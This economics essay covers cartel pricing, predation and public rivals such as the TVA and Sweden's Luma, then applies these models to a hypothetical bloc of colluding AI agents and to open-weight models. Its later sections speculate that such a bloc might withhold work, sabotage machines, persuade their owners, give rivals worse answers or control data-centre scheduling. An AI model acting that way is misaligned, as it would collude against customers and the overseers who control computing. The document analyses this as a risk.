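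Bell may never have recovered its losses in Madison itself. But other independent companies followed the contest closely, and a group that wanted to enter Milwaukee could not raise the capital. Bell had monopolies in Milwaukee and Chicago, where it earned returns of 10 and 16 per cent respectively between 1913 and 1935, while its capital cost 5 to 6 per cent. Bolton and colleagues conclude that the profits from Bell's reputation covered its losses from the price war. Bell also pressed banks not to finance its rivals, so the low prices explain only part of its success.

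### Ships, tobacco and sugar

Most of the best evidence on predation comes from before the First World War, when American law against it was new or weakly enforced and Britain allowed it. British shipping lines then ran cartels, known as conferences, on the routes to India, South Africa and the Far East. On the China route, one conference sent empty ships to Hankow to underbid an outsider. A judge later said that the conference itself could not have stayed in business at such rates.

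Scott Morton collected 47 cases in which a line entered one of these routes between 1879 and 1929. The conferences fought 14 of the entrants and accepted others without a fight. A typical war lasted about three months and halved rates to the ports the entrant served. Some entrants left, while others joined the conference, perhaps with a smaller share of the sailings than they had wanted.

These price wars were probably deliberate attacks rather than ordinary competition. Rates sometimes returned to exactly their old level on the day the entrant joined the conference. In their letters, conference members discussed forcing one shipowner, Strick, to accept unprofitable rates. But Scott Morton had no detailed cost records, so she could not show that prices were below cost in the sense American courts now require.

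The conferences were more likely to fight weak entrants, such as firms less than five years old, which had small cash reserves and few established customers. This fits the theory that predators attack rivals with limited finance. Podolny and Scott Morton (1999), in *Social Status, Entry and Predation*, found that owners of high social status were 40 per cent less likely to face a price war. The time since the previous war made no difference, though one might expect it to matter if the conferences were fighting to keep up a reputation.

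The American Tobacco Company used price wars to buy its rivals more cheaply. Malcolm Burns (1986) studied the rivals it acquired around 1900 and found that predation had lowered the prices it paid. Rivals that sold out peacefully also accepted less, apparently because they had seen what happened to others. As we saw earlier, a price war doesn't change the price of a buyout if both sides lose the same amount. But American Tobacco could keep its own losses down by secretly running firms that seemed independent and cut prices only where the victim did business.

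Genesove and Mullin found that the Sugar Trust, which dominated American sugar refining, also priced below cost, and they argue that it was trying to drive out recent entrants. Their evidence is a more direct answer to McGee than the shipping wars are, because they compared prices with costs.

None of this shows how common predation was. In a 1969 survey of American court cases, Roland Koller judged that firms had attempted predation in 7 of 23 well-documented cases and succeeded in 4. Zerbe and Cooper later re-examined Koller's cases from 1940 onwards, added newer ones, and found predatory pricing in 27 of 40. Both surveys leave out disputes that ended in a settlement or a forced sale, where predation probably worked best.

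### Who pays for a cartel's war?

The shipping conferences found ways to share losses, despite the Supreme Court's objection that a group can't. Members paid one another directly, and many put about half of their freight revenue into a common pool, which they divided according to agreed shares. The others could therefore compensate a line that carried more cargo at the low rates. This was easier because the law did not force members to hide such payments, though they still argued about how to respond to each entrant.

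Joseph Harrington (1989) showed that the threat of losing the cartel's profits can also make members join a price war. In his model, firms collude in a market that is almost free to enter and agree to cut prices if a new firm enters. If a member refuses to join the price war, the collusion ends.

For example, suppose each member earns 20 a period from collusion, would lose 8 a period in a price war lasting four periods, and values next period's money at 90% of today's. In today's money, the war would cost each member about 28, and the profits that return afterwards would be worth about 131. If a member that refused to fight would face competition and earn nothing, it does better to fight. A newcomer that expects this will stay away even if entry would cost it very little, so the war need never happen. But the newcomer must believe that the members would rather fight than renegotiate and let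 it in.

### Raising a rival's costs

A cartel can also weaken outsiders by raising their costs instead of cutting its own price. In an earlier example, a cartel's profit rose from 1,600 to 3,025 when the outsiders' lowest cost per unit was 60 instead of 40. The cartel would therefore pay up to 1,425 a period to raise outsiders' costs by 20 a unit. If doing so also added 5 to its own unit costs, it would still earn 2,500.

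The cartel has no losses to recoup here beyond what it spends to bring the change about. It gains from the start, and the next newcomer usually faces the same obstacle. Even a Cato Institute article sceptical of these theories accepts that such methods need not cost the predator more than its victims. Buyers fare worse than in a price war because they never get temporarily low prices.

Some of these methods rely on controlling something that outsiders need. *Are Public Enterprises the Only Credible Predators* lists cutting off an essential input among the alternatives to predatory pricing, and Scheffman mentions patents, contracts and investments. Bell refused to connect independent telephone companies to its network, even some that did not compete with it. This hurt them because a telephone that reaches only one town is worth much less to a subscriber, even if the local service is good.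 Bell also bought firms that made equipment for the independents.

The shipping conferences instead gave rebates to loyal customers. A merchant who shipped only with the conference for six months, and then for another six to nine, got back about 10 per cent of the first six months' freight bill. A merchant who switched could lose 10 per cent of a whole year's bill. Suppose a merchant spent £1,000 a year on freight, and a new line had room for only a fifth of the cargo. Using the new line would cost the merchant £100 in rebates, so the line would have to carry that fifth for £100 instead of the normal £200 just to make up for the loss. The conference had to pay the rebates, but they worked against every entrant at once.

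Licensing rules can be cheaper still, because the state enforces them. If a town required each new taxi firm to own 50 cars, the existing firms could keep small competitors out without cutting fares or watching for new entrants. Such a rule could last for years if nobody with influence objected.

These methods also have limits. A cartel that refuses to sell an input gives up the income from it, and outsiders may find another supplier or invent a substitute. Rivals can sue, and governments can change the rules, sometimes at the cartel's expense. When American states began to regulate telephone companies, Bell probably lost some of its freedom to raise prices.

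## Can governments create outside rivals on purpose?

Regulating Bell's prices did not give telephone customers another seller. A government can add supply by setting up or sponsoring a competitor. It can use another producer's costs to judge whether a price is fair. It can also make private entry easier, for example by approving generic drugs faster, which Starc and Wollmann estimated would be worth $612 million to $1.5 billion to buyers.

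A yardstick adds no supply, so it helps only if a regulator, court or legislature can act on it. Easier entry works only if private firms want to enter the market. A public competitor depends on neither, but taxpayers bear the loss if it fails.

### Setting a price from other firms' costs

Suppose ten water companies each have a local monopoly and supply 100 units a year at a cost of 10 per unit. A company can lower its unit cost by x if it spends 12.5x² a year on better equipment. Lowering it by 4 costs 200 a year and saves 400. Lowering it by 1 more would cost another 112.5 and save only another 100, so 4 is about the right amount. But if the regulator sets each company's price at that company's own cost, customers get the whole saving and the company has no reason to spend the 200.

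Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed basing each firm's price on the costs of identical firms instead. Firm i's profit is then

(pᵢ − cᵢ) × q(pᵢ) − R(cᵢ) + Tᵢ,

where cᵢ is its unit cost, q(pᵢ) is the quantity it sells and R(cᵢ) is what it spends to get its cost down to cᵢ. The price pᵢ is the average unit cost of the other firms, and Tᵢ is a payment equal to their average spending on cost-cutting. The firm can't change pᵢ or Tᵢ, so it keeps everything it saves and cuts costs as far as is worthwhile. In the example, all ten companies get their unit cost down to 6. Each receives a price of 6 and a payment of 200, so its customers pay 800 a year instead of 1,000.

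Real firms differ, but a regulator can adjust for differences it can observe, such as hilly terrain. Shleifer thought the scheme was very similar to how Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, pays hospitals a set amount for each type of case.

The scheme fails if the companies collude on what they report. Suppose all ten secretly get their costs down to 6 but report costs of 10 and no spending. Each collects 1,000, spends 800 and keeps 200, and the regulator sees ten reports that agree. A member of an ordinary price cartel can win customers at once by cheating, but a water company would gain nothing by reporting honestly, because its report affects only the other companies' prices.

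*Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives* (Chong and Huet, 2006) models two firms that face such a regulator repeatedly, and finds that collusion is harder to sustain when the regulator rewards a firm for telling the truth. The reward may have to be large. If a company values a pound next year at 80p and would lose 200 a year in future profits by exposing the others, those profits are worth 200 × 0.8/(1 − 0.8), or 800, equal to the company's true running costs for a year.

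An independent public company gives the regulator a cost figure that the colluders don't control. Even if the company were wasteful and cost 900 a year to run, customers elsewhere would save 100 if the regulator paid every company at that rate. But the regulator would have to rely on the public company's figure alone. Averaging its unit cost of 9 with nine false reports of 10 would lower the price only to 9.90.

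### When a public firm competes

Economists call a market with both public and private firms a mixed oligopoly. In the simplest models, the public firm tries to maximise the total gain to buyers and producers, so it increases output until the price equals the cost of its last unit.

In the earlier market, buyers want 200 − P units and private firms can make each unit for 40. Suppose a public firm can make each unit for 60, and all firms choose output at the same time.

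| | Price | Buyers' gain | Private profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel alone | 120 | 3,200 | 6,400 | 9,600 |
| Cartel and public firm | 60 | 9,800 | 400 | 10,200 |
| Three competing firms | 80 | 7,200 | 4,800 | 12,000 |
| Three competing firms and public firm | 60 | 9,800 | 1,200 | 11,000 |

Against a cartel, even this inefficient public firm raises the total. Where three private firms already compete, it lowers the price but also lowers the total, because some of the 80 units it makes at a cost of 60 each replace units that cost 40. If it pursued profit instead, the total would fall less, to about 11,800, with a price of 76. Giovanni De Fraja and Flavio Delbono showed in 1989 that a public firm can sometimes serve the public better by pursuing profit.

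A public firm may have high costs because it can't easily go bankrupt, or because ministers also want it to protect jobs or keep a particular plant open. It may also stop competing with the cartel. A government that relies on the firm's profits gains from the cartel's high prices, as any private outsider does, and the firm's managers may hope to work for the companies they are supposed to undercut. Most of OPEC's members sell their oil through state-owned companies, so public ownership doesn't keep a producer out of a cartel.

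### Electricity from the Tennessee River

In his 1932 election campaign, Franklin Roosevelt argued that public power plants would give Americans a yardstick for judging private electricity prices. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) the following year to build dams for navigation, flood control and electricity. The TVA first charged households 3 cents per kilowatt-hour for the first 50 kilowatt-hours a month and 2 cents for the next 150. At the time, American households paid about 5.5 cents on average.

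Nearby private companies cut their rates, and households used more electricity. But the cuts are weak evidence that the yardstick worked, because generating costs were also falling and the companies faced tighter regulation and the threat of losing whole towns to the TVA. In 1939 the largest private group in the region sold its Tennessee business to the TVA and local public suppliers for about $79 million.

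The companies had always objected that the yardstick was unfair. The TVA could borrow cheaply and did not pay ordinary taxes. It also had to decide how much of each dam's cost to charge to electricity. If a dam costs $100 million and also prevents floods, the TVA could reasonably charge $40 million or $70 million to electricity, and no accounting rule can settle which is right. The low rates showed that households would use much more electricity if it were cheaper, which private companies had doubted, but not what a private company's costs should have been. The TVA also replaced the private suppliers across most of its region, so residents there still had a monopoly supplier.

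### A lamp factory owned by its customers

In the 1920s, leading makers of electric lamps formed the Phoebus cartel, which divided up national markets and pooled patents. Its members made 80 to 90 per cent of Europe's lamps until the Second World War, according to *The Electric-Lamp Industry* (Bright, 1949). The cartel also limited a lamp's life to 1,000 hours, though a British inquiry later accepted this as a reasonable compromise between life and brightness.

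Sweden's consumer cooperatives decided to make their own lamps. Their Luma factory in Stockholm produced its first lamp in September 1930, according to *A story from LUMA to LED*, a history by its successor company, Aura Light. By 1935 Luma was making 4.2 million lamps a year, a third of Swedish production. Cooperatives in Norway, Denmark and Finland joined the venture, and Bright credits the venture with forcing down the cartel's prices.

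Luma had little reason to keep its price close to the cartel's, because its owners were shoppers who would have paid that price themselves. It could also sell its lamps through cooperative shops, so it didn't have to persuade retailers that depended on the cartel to stock them. But Luma never threatened the cartel across Europe. The Second World War broke up the cartel in 1939, and Luma kept making lamps in Sweden.

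### Aluminium plants left over from the war

Alcoa was the only American producer of new aluminium until 1941, when Reynolds Metals entered with the help of a federal loan. During the war, the government needed aluminium for aircraft, so it paid for many more plants, most of which Alcoa ran. In 1945 an appeals court ruled that Alcoa had illegally monopolised the market, but it put off deciding on a remedy until the government had disposed of the plants.

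The government sold or leased most of the plants to Reynolds and to Kaiser, a newcomer to aluminium, for much less than they had cost to build. It also persuaded Alcoa to license a patented process that one of the plants needed. By 1950 Alcoa had about 51 per cent of American capacity, Reynolds 31 per cent and Kaiser 18 per cent.

Taxpayers had therefore already paid the sunk cost that would normally deter an entrant. Reynolds and Kaiser both stayed in business, and the government didn't have to run an aluminium company in peacetime. But the three producers usually charged the same list price, often following Alcoa. The sales ended a monopoly without creating a competitive fringe, and few governments have nearly new factories to sell below cost.

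### California's insulin

Three companies, Eli Lilly, Sanofi and Novo Nordisk, supply more than 90 per cent of the world's insulin. A state can want another supplier without proof that the three collude. California signed a $50 million contract with Civica, the hospitals' non-profit drug maker, to develop insulin for the state's own label, CalRx.

The first product went on sale in January 2026. Pharmacies pay $45 for a pack of five pens, and the recommended maximum retail price is $55, according to CalRx (2025). Popular brands cost $89 to $411 a pack before discounts, according to state figures reported in KFF Health News' *Newsom Promotes Affordable Insulin*. Seven months after the launch, California had distributed more than 120,000 packs. If each patient used one pack a month, that would be enough for about 17,000 people. Nearly 3.7 million adults in the state have been diagnosed with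 diabetes, though many don't need insulin.

Some pharmacists had never heard of the product when KFF Health News asked. Many insured patients already pay no more than $35 a month for insulin, so a low list price may not save them anything. Insurers also have to add a drug to their approved lists, and only four had agreed to. Geoffrey Joyce, a health policy researcher at the University of Southern California, called the programme largely symbolic so far.

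The programme also has not yet added a new manufacturer. Biocon, an established manufacturer, makes the insulin, and Civica sells it under the state's brand while developing its own version. Until that version is ready, California has a new seller with a simpler price but still depends on a private company for the drug.

Civica has had more success with a prostate cancer drug, abiraterone. Patients who bought its version saved 64 per cent compared with other generic sources, according to BCBSA's *BCBS companies expand lower-cost insulin*. BCBSA, an association of health insurers, isn't a neutral source, because it helped to create the Civica business that sells the drug. Patients may have gained more from abiraterone than from insulin because the rival generics were still expensive, whereas insulin makers had already capped what many patients paid.

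### Switzerland's public AI model

Public institutions have started to build AI models too. One of the most complete examples is Switzerland's Apertus, which the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich released with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. Its developers have published the model's weights, its training code and details of its training data. The larger version has 70 billion parameters.

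The main training run took about three months and more than 6 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour). *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports the use of up to 4,096 chips at once. Renting the chips at an illustrative $2 an hour each would cost about $12 million, not counting salaries, failed experiments or data preparation. The electricity alone cost over a million Swiss francs, according to *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW).

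*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2026) reports the developers' comparison of Apertus with other models. Llama 3.3, from Meta, is an open-weight model of the same size, and EuroLLM is a smaller European project.

| Average score | Apertus 70B | EuroLLM 22B (preview) | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60.0 | 59.1 | 85.7 |
| Mathematics | 51.6 | 49.9 | 68.6 |
| Reasoning | 55.2 | 52.0 | 80.8 |
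| Common sense | 66.7 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| Cultural knowledge | 61.5 | 57.0 | 69.6 |

Llama was not among the strongest commercial models even when Apertus came out. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimated that it was about two years behind the best American models at its launch, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

Some of the gap comes from rules that the developers chose to follow. They removed web pages whose owners had opted out of AI training, even if the owners opted out after the pages were collected. They also discarded later training material that lacked a suitable licence. In a test on the smaller model, discarding this material lowered the average score on 13 benchmarks from 0.466 to 0.435.

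An updated version, Apertus 1.5, followed in July 2026. The Zurich agency Liip tried it in a chatbot that answers questions about the city. Liip's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that Apertus rose from 40 to 59 per cent on one quality measure, while the commercial alternative rose from 70 to 87 per cent as Liip moved to a newer model. Apertus had improved a great deal, but the gap remained close to 30 points.

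Apertus's developers want to give researchers, companies and public bodies a model they can inspect and adapt, and to train specialists. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told CSCS (2026) that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider. Swissinfo reports at least 70 outside deployments.

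Apertus is part of the Swiss AI Initiative, which has more than 800 researchers and access to over 20 million GPU hours a year, according to EPFL's *A language model built for the public good*. Other governments have announced bigger sums. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for several "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chip maker Nvidia promised $152 million for open models from the non-profit institute Ai2, with Nvidia paying slightly more than half. These programmes provide computing power or research tools, which don't guarantee a stronger public model.

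### How independent is Apertus?

A public AI model could help against an AI bloc only if the bloc had no influence over it. Apertus's developers trained it from scratch on public data, which makes it more independent than a product that a government buys and relabels. But in later training, Hernández-Cano and colleagues used answers written by other language models, and scored answers using either a separately trained model or a language model as judge. This is partly distillation, so those models' preferences may have influenced what Apertus learned to prefer. Apertus 1.5 continued the training of the first version, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, so it probably inherited some of that influence.

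The hardware is less independent. Apertus was trained on Nvidia chips in a Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) computer, using software adapted from Nvidia's, and employees of both companies co-wrote the engineering paper. SATW says Switzerland was fortunate to buy the chips before the United States restricted their export. If a supplier stopped selling chips, the existing machine would still work, but Switzerland might be unable to build a larger one.

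The project's staff are its most independent part. More than 100 scientists from Swiss universities took part, and they can explain how the model was made without asking a company. This knowledge could outlast any one version of the model. Apertus also provides a limited basis for comparison, since its published records show what it takes to train such a model. The records are little help in estimating the cost of a much more capable model, so a bloc could still exaggerate what its own work cost.

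### A rival kept in reserve

Roosevelt compared a town's right to run its own electricity supply to a birch rod in the cupboard, which a parent takes out only when scolding fails. In the same way, a rival that is big enough can hold down prices even while it sells nothing.

The cartel in the earlier example makes units for 40 each and charges 120. Suppose the government has a plant that can make 60 units for 60 each, and will run it whenever the price is above 60. If the cartel charges just under 60, it sells 140 units and earns about 2,800. If it charges more than 60, it loses 60 sales to the plant and can earn at most 2,500. So the cartel charges just under 60, and the government doesn't run the plant.

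Now suppose the plant can make only 40 units. The cartel then earns the most, 3,600, by charging 100 and letting the plant sell all it can. The smaller plant always runs at full capacity but lowers the price by only 20, while the larger one never runs and lowers it by 60. A finance ministry that judged the plants by their sales would close the larger one, even though it helps buyers more. Buyers gain 6,600 a period from the larger plant, so it's worth paying up to that amount to keep it ready.

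The larger plant loses much of this effect if it takes a year to start. The cartel can then charge 120 for that year, cut its price when the plant opens, and raise it again once the plant has closed for lack of customers. Buyers could prevent this by signing contracts with the plant in advance, so that it would still have sales after the cartel cut its price.

Poor quality weakens a reserve in the same way as high costs. If each unit from the plant is worth 30 less to buyers than one from the cartel, they won't switch until the cartel charges more than 90. If the difference is 60, the plant has no effect, because the cartel wouldn't charge more than 120 anyway. Apertus might therefore limit the price of translating Swiss government documents, which some customers already prefer to use it for. It would do little to limit the price of complicated work by AI agents, where Swissinfo reports that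 it still trails other open-weight models.

The capacity to run the model matters as much as the model itself. Public AI, which offers Apertus to the public, set aside more than 115,000 GPU hours for it, according to its *With love, from Switzerland* (2025). That equals about 13 chips running for a year. The Swiss supercomputer has 10,752 of the chips used for training, and its operators can reassign them, as they did temporarily to speed up the work on Apertus. A government could therefore use most of a public AI reserve for climate models and physics, and taxpayers would not have to pay for idle machines. But just one of the largest announced data centres would hold about ten times as many chips, and using all 10,752 for Apertus would interrupt the country's other research.

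## Could new and open-weight AI models supply enough to limit an AI bloc?

Amazon's open-weight model Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 1.1 terabytes, several times the memory of a typical AI chip. Downloads of it would add to outside supply only if the people who downloaded it had machines that could run it.

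Outsiders who are short of chips resemble the fringe with a fixed capacity of K units, against which the cartel's best price was 120 − K/2. In that example, competitive output was 160 units at a price of 40. If outsiders can supply a tenth of that output, or 16 units, the cartel's price falls only from 120 to 112. They would have to supply 80 units to halve its markup.

If a unit is a piece of work that an AI agent does, K depends on how many chips the outsiders have, how much work their model does per chip, and how much of that work is good enough for customers. Suppose the outsiders can supply 16 units with a model as efficient as the bloc's. If their model needed twice as much computing per task, K would fall to 8 and the price would be 116. If it needed half as much, K would rise to 32 and the price would be 104.

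### Who controls the idle machines?

Members of an ordinary cartel own the facilities they leave idle, whereas AI agents mostly run on computers that belong to companies and governments. If the agents withheld their work, the owners could run a different model on those computers.

Suppose the world's chips can do exactly 160 units of work with the bloc's models, and the chips' owners run an open-weight model on every chip the bloc isn't using. If that model is as good and as efficient as the bloc's, total output stays at 160 whatever the bloc does, and the price stays at 40.

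If the open model gets only half as much work out of each chip, the bloc regains some power. When the bloc does q units, outsiders do (160 − q)/2, and the price is

200 − q − (160 − q)/2 = 120 − q/2.

If the outsiders' work costs 60 a unit and the bloc's costs 40, the bloc profits most by supplying 80 units at a price of 80. That price is still far below 112, the price when outsiders had chips for only 16 units and nobody could switch the rest.

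A bloc would therefore want to stop the owners from switching, perhaps by sabotaging the machines or persuading the people in charge of them. This is an inference from the model, since no group of agents has ever withheld its work on this scale.

### Three new open-weight models

Three large open-weight models came out within about six weeks in the autumn of 2026. The French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, its trillion-parameter model, in late October, according to The Next Web. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. By comparison, makers of generic drugs took about five years to enter a cartel's market.

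*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far an open-weight model trails by finding when a publicly available closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, first reached the same score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177 days behind. Both had matched models from Anthropic, an American developer whose newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, led the index.

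By coincidence, 3 December was also when the gap would close according to a projection in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026), which extended the trend on a related index. Dborin doubted the projection because the average lag across 18 separate tests had stayed at just under five months.

There is some evidence that open models are catching up faster. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that, with each new era, open models took half as long to match the era's first closed model. But the leading closed models keep improving in the meantime. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for the first part of 2026, and its publication *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted that the lag had widened slightly since October 2025.

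The lag also varies with the task. It is six to seven months for cybersecurity, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and about seven months for using photographs to work out how to assemble furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

All these estimates compare released models. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased ones. If a bloc included unreleased models, outsiders would be further behind than estimated.

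Amazon (2026) compared the three newcomers with leading closed models. The table gives scores out of 100, and the last column shows the best closed model in each test.

| Type of work | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Mistral Large 4 | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (public test) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 59.1 | 75.2 |
| Office automation | 73.3 | 70.0 | 57.8 | 76.4 |
| Amazon's own software tasks | 58.6 | 65.4 | 39.4 | 85.3 |
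| Scientific computing | 35.7 | 21.3 | 3.1 | 70.2 |
| Amazon's very long tasks | 13.1 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 72.6 |

Although Amazon ran most of these tests and had a product to promote, open models did not do well on the hardest work. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads on the public coding test but trails by 27 points on Amazon's private software tasks. The private tasks may be harder, or developers may have trained their models to do well on public tests.

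### Where the second-best model is good enough

A weaker model can still compete on price. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo costs $1.41 per attempt at one of the company's software tasks and succeeds 65.4 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 succeeds 85.3 per cent of the time but costs about ten times as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

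Suppose checking each attempt costs h, and the customer runs failed attempts again until one succeeds. The average cost of a success is

(1.41 + h)/0.654 with Ergo, and (14.10 + h)/0.853 with Opus.

If an automatic test checks the work for free, a success costs about $2.16 with Ergo and $16.50 with Opus. The two cost the same when h, the cost of checking each attempt, is about $40. If an engineer has to spend an hour on each attempt, Opus is probably cheaper. This comparison assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which favours Ergo, because it may never succeed at some of the tasks it fails.

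Differences in reliability that a customer would barely notice on a single step also grow over a long job. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a hundred steps without error 37 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for a model that gets each step right 99.8 per cent of the time. This may partly explain why open models do so much worse on Amazon's very long tasks.

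A bloc can charge at most the outsider's price plus what the customer would lose from lower quality, as with the government's reserve plant. For processing invoices, that loss may be small. But if a drug company expects the best system to be worth $50 million more to it than the next best, a cheap offer from an outsider does almost nothing to limit the bloc's price.

Contests are a special case because a good model may be worth little if the opponent has a better one. For example, a bank that defends its network with a model six months behind the attacker's may miss flaws that the attacker finds.

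Outsiders would therefore limit the terms a bloc could demand for routine work much more than for the hardest work. A bloc might try to extend its power to routine work by refusing to do the hardest work for customers who used outsiders for the rest, much as the shipping conferences withheld rebates from merchants who used outside shipping lines.

### What falling prices can and can't tell us

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given test score with AI has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

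This could let outsiders supply much more. If the whole 13-fold fall came from using fewer chips per task, outsiders who can supply 16 units this year could supply 208 next year, more than the 160 that buyers would want even at the competitive price. But some of the fall probably comes from cheaper chips and smaller profit margins. People also find new and harder uses for AI, and Epoch AI's newsletter reported in June that demand for models' output seemed to be growing much faster than supply.

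The leading companies' costs are falling too. For this reason, Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten those companies less than they appear to. An open model that does last year's work at a tenth of last year's price has no price advantage over a closed model that does the same.

Roodman and Bye found that the cost of achieving a given score falls by 66 per cent a quarter at first, and about half as fast two years later. They suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up.

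That evidence is about companies and may not apply to a bloc. Closed models from rival companies compete with one another today. If their agents all belonged to one bloc, only the outsiders would still push the price down, and nobody knows how much of the 13-fold fall would remain.

### Paying for the next model

Outsiders will stay within a few months of the leaders only if someone keeps training new models. If open releases stopped now and the leaders kept going, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be about 15 months behind in a year.

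Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The quarterly figure covers more than training, but it suggests how much a company now has to spend to stay in front. The same amount would pay for roughly 800 training runs like that of the Swiss public model Apertus.

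Developers of open models can manage with fewer resources, partly because they can copy methods that others have tried. They still need a reason to release the weights. Amazon can earn money by hosting Ergo on its own chips, so it may gain even if nobody pays for the model itself. But a company can stop releasing weights whenever its interests change.

Ergo's licence shows how a developer can keep some control over outside supply. A company that wants to sell access to Ergo needs a separate agreement with Amazon if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 months. At Amazon's own prices of $1 to $3 per million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), $20 million buys 7 to 20 trillion tokens. Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. So the hosts with enough capacity to limit a bloc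 would need Amazon's permission.

### Keeping chips away from outsiders

Fireworks' token volume was about twice what OpenAI had handled through its service for software developers a few months earlier. Tokens from different models aren't equivalent, but open models already have a good deal of computing capacity. Some of it is spread across millions of home computers, which a bloc would struggle to control. According to Epoch AI, the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less.

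The large data centres would be easier to control. A few cloud companies own many of them, Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips, and demand for chips still exceeds supply. Amazon develops models, designs chips and rents out computers, so it can tune all three to work together. A customer who moves from Claude to Ergo may therefore still depend on Amazon's machines.

A bloc with money, or with a rich company on its side, could buy up capacity. In the example, chips for 16 units would earn outsiders 72 a unit, or 1,152 a period. Keeping those chips from them would raise the bloc's profit from 5,184 to 6,400, a gain of 1,216. The bloc could therefore outbid the outsiders and leave the chips idle, as German cement producers did when they bought plants to close them. But it would have to keep buying, because chip makers would go on producing more.

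Agents may also come to manage data centres and decide which jobs run first. A bloc could then delay outsiders' work without buying anything. This is speculative, but Bell weakened rival telephone companies in a similar way, by refusing to connect them to its network.

### Limits on distillation

Cloutier and colleagues list distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, among the ways followers catch up. Leading developers can make distillation harder by banning customers who collect outputs on a large scale or by hiding their models' reasoning.

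A bloc would have the same option, and perhaps more control over it, since its agents would produce the outputs themselves. They could refuse to explain their methods or give rivals slightly worse answers. But a bloc that sells its work has to give customers something useful, and any software it writes or problem it solves could help to train an outside model. Customers would also be willing to pay less as the bloc withheld more.

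Some American officials have already suggested limiting Chinese open models because of alleged distillation from American ones, according to Tech Policy Press. If such limits kept Kimi K3.1 Pro out of the United States, the best open model available to Americans would be Ergo, and the lag they faced would rise from 93 days to 177.

### Licensing and export rules

In June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the American government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, considers the result a licensing system in practice. OpenAI initially limited the release of one model at the government's request.

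The Commerce Department went further with Anthropic. On 12 June it required a licence before any foreigner could use Anthropic's two most advanced models (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The models were available again on 1 July.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers. That uncertainty probably deters a new developer more than an established one, which can ask officials directly and has other products to sell while it waits. Even a 30-day delay can be expensive, because at the early rate Roodman and Bye found,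 the price of a new level of performance falls by about 30 per cent in the first month.

But so far these rules have burdened the leaders more than the open-weight fringe. The American review leaves out open-weight models, partly because Nvidia and others campaigned for them, according to Tech Policy Press. Competitors also took advantage of Anthropic's trouble. The Japanese developer Sakana advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls", Lawfare reported, and the American contractor Palantir recommended open weights to its customers.

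American courts may limit regulation of open-weight models. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne. The draft would restrict the deployment of some models abroad but not access to them through websites or apps. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

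Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks after the draft rules appeared, so the draft hasn't stopped Chinese releases, though the final rules still could. Over the summer, officials had discussed keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*.

Neither government could easily withdraw a model that is already public. Khawam observes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so a bloc would also find existing open models hard to suppress. The bloc's human allies would achieve more by pressing for limits on future releases, or on the data centres that host them.

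### The safety case for limits

The same loss of control is the main safety argument against releasing weights, because users can remove an open model's guardrails and nobody can recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

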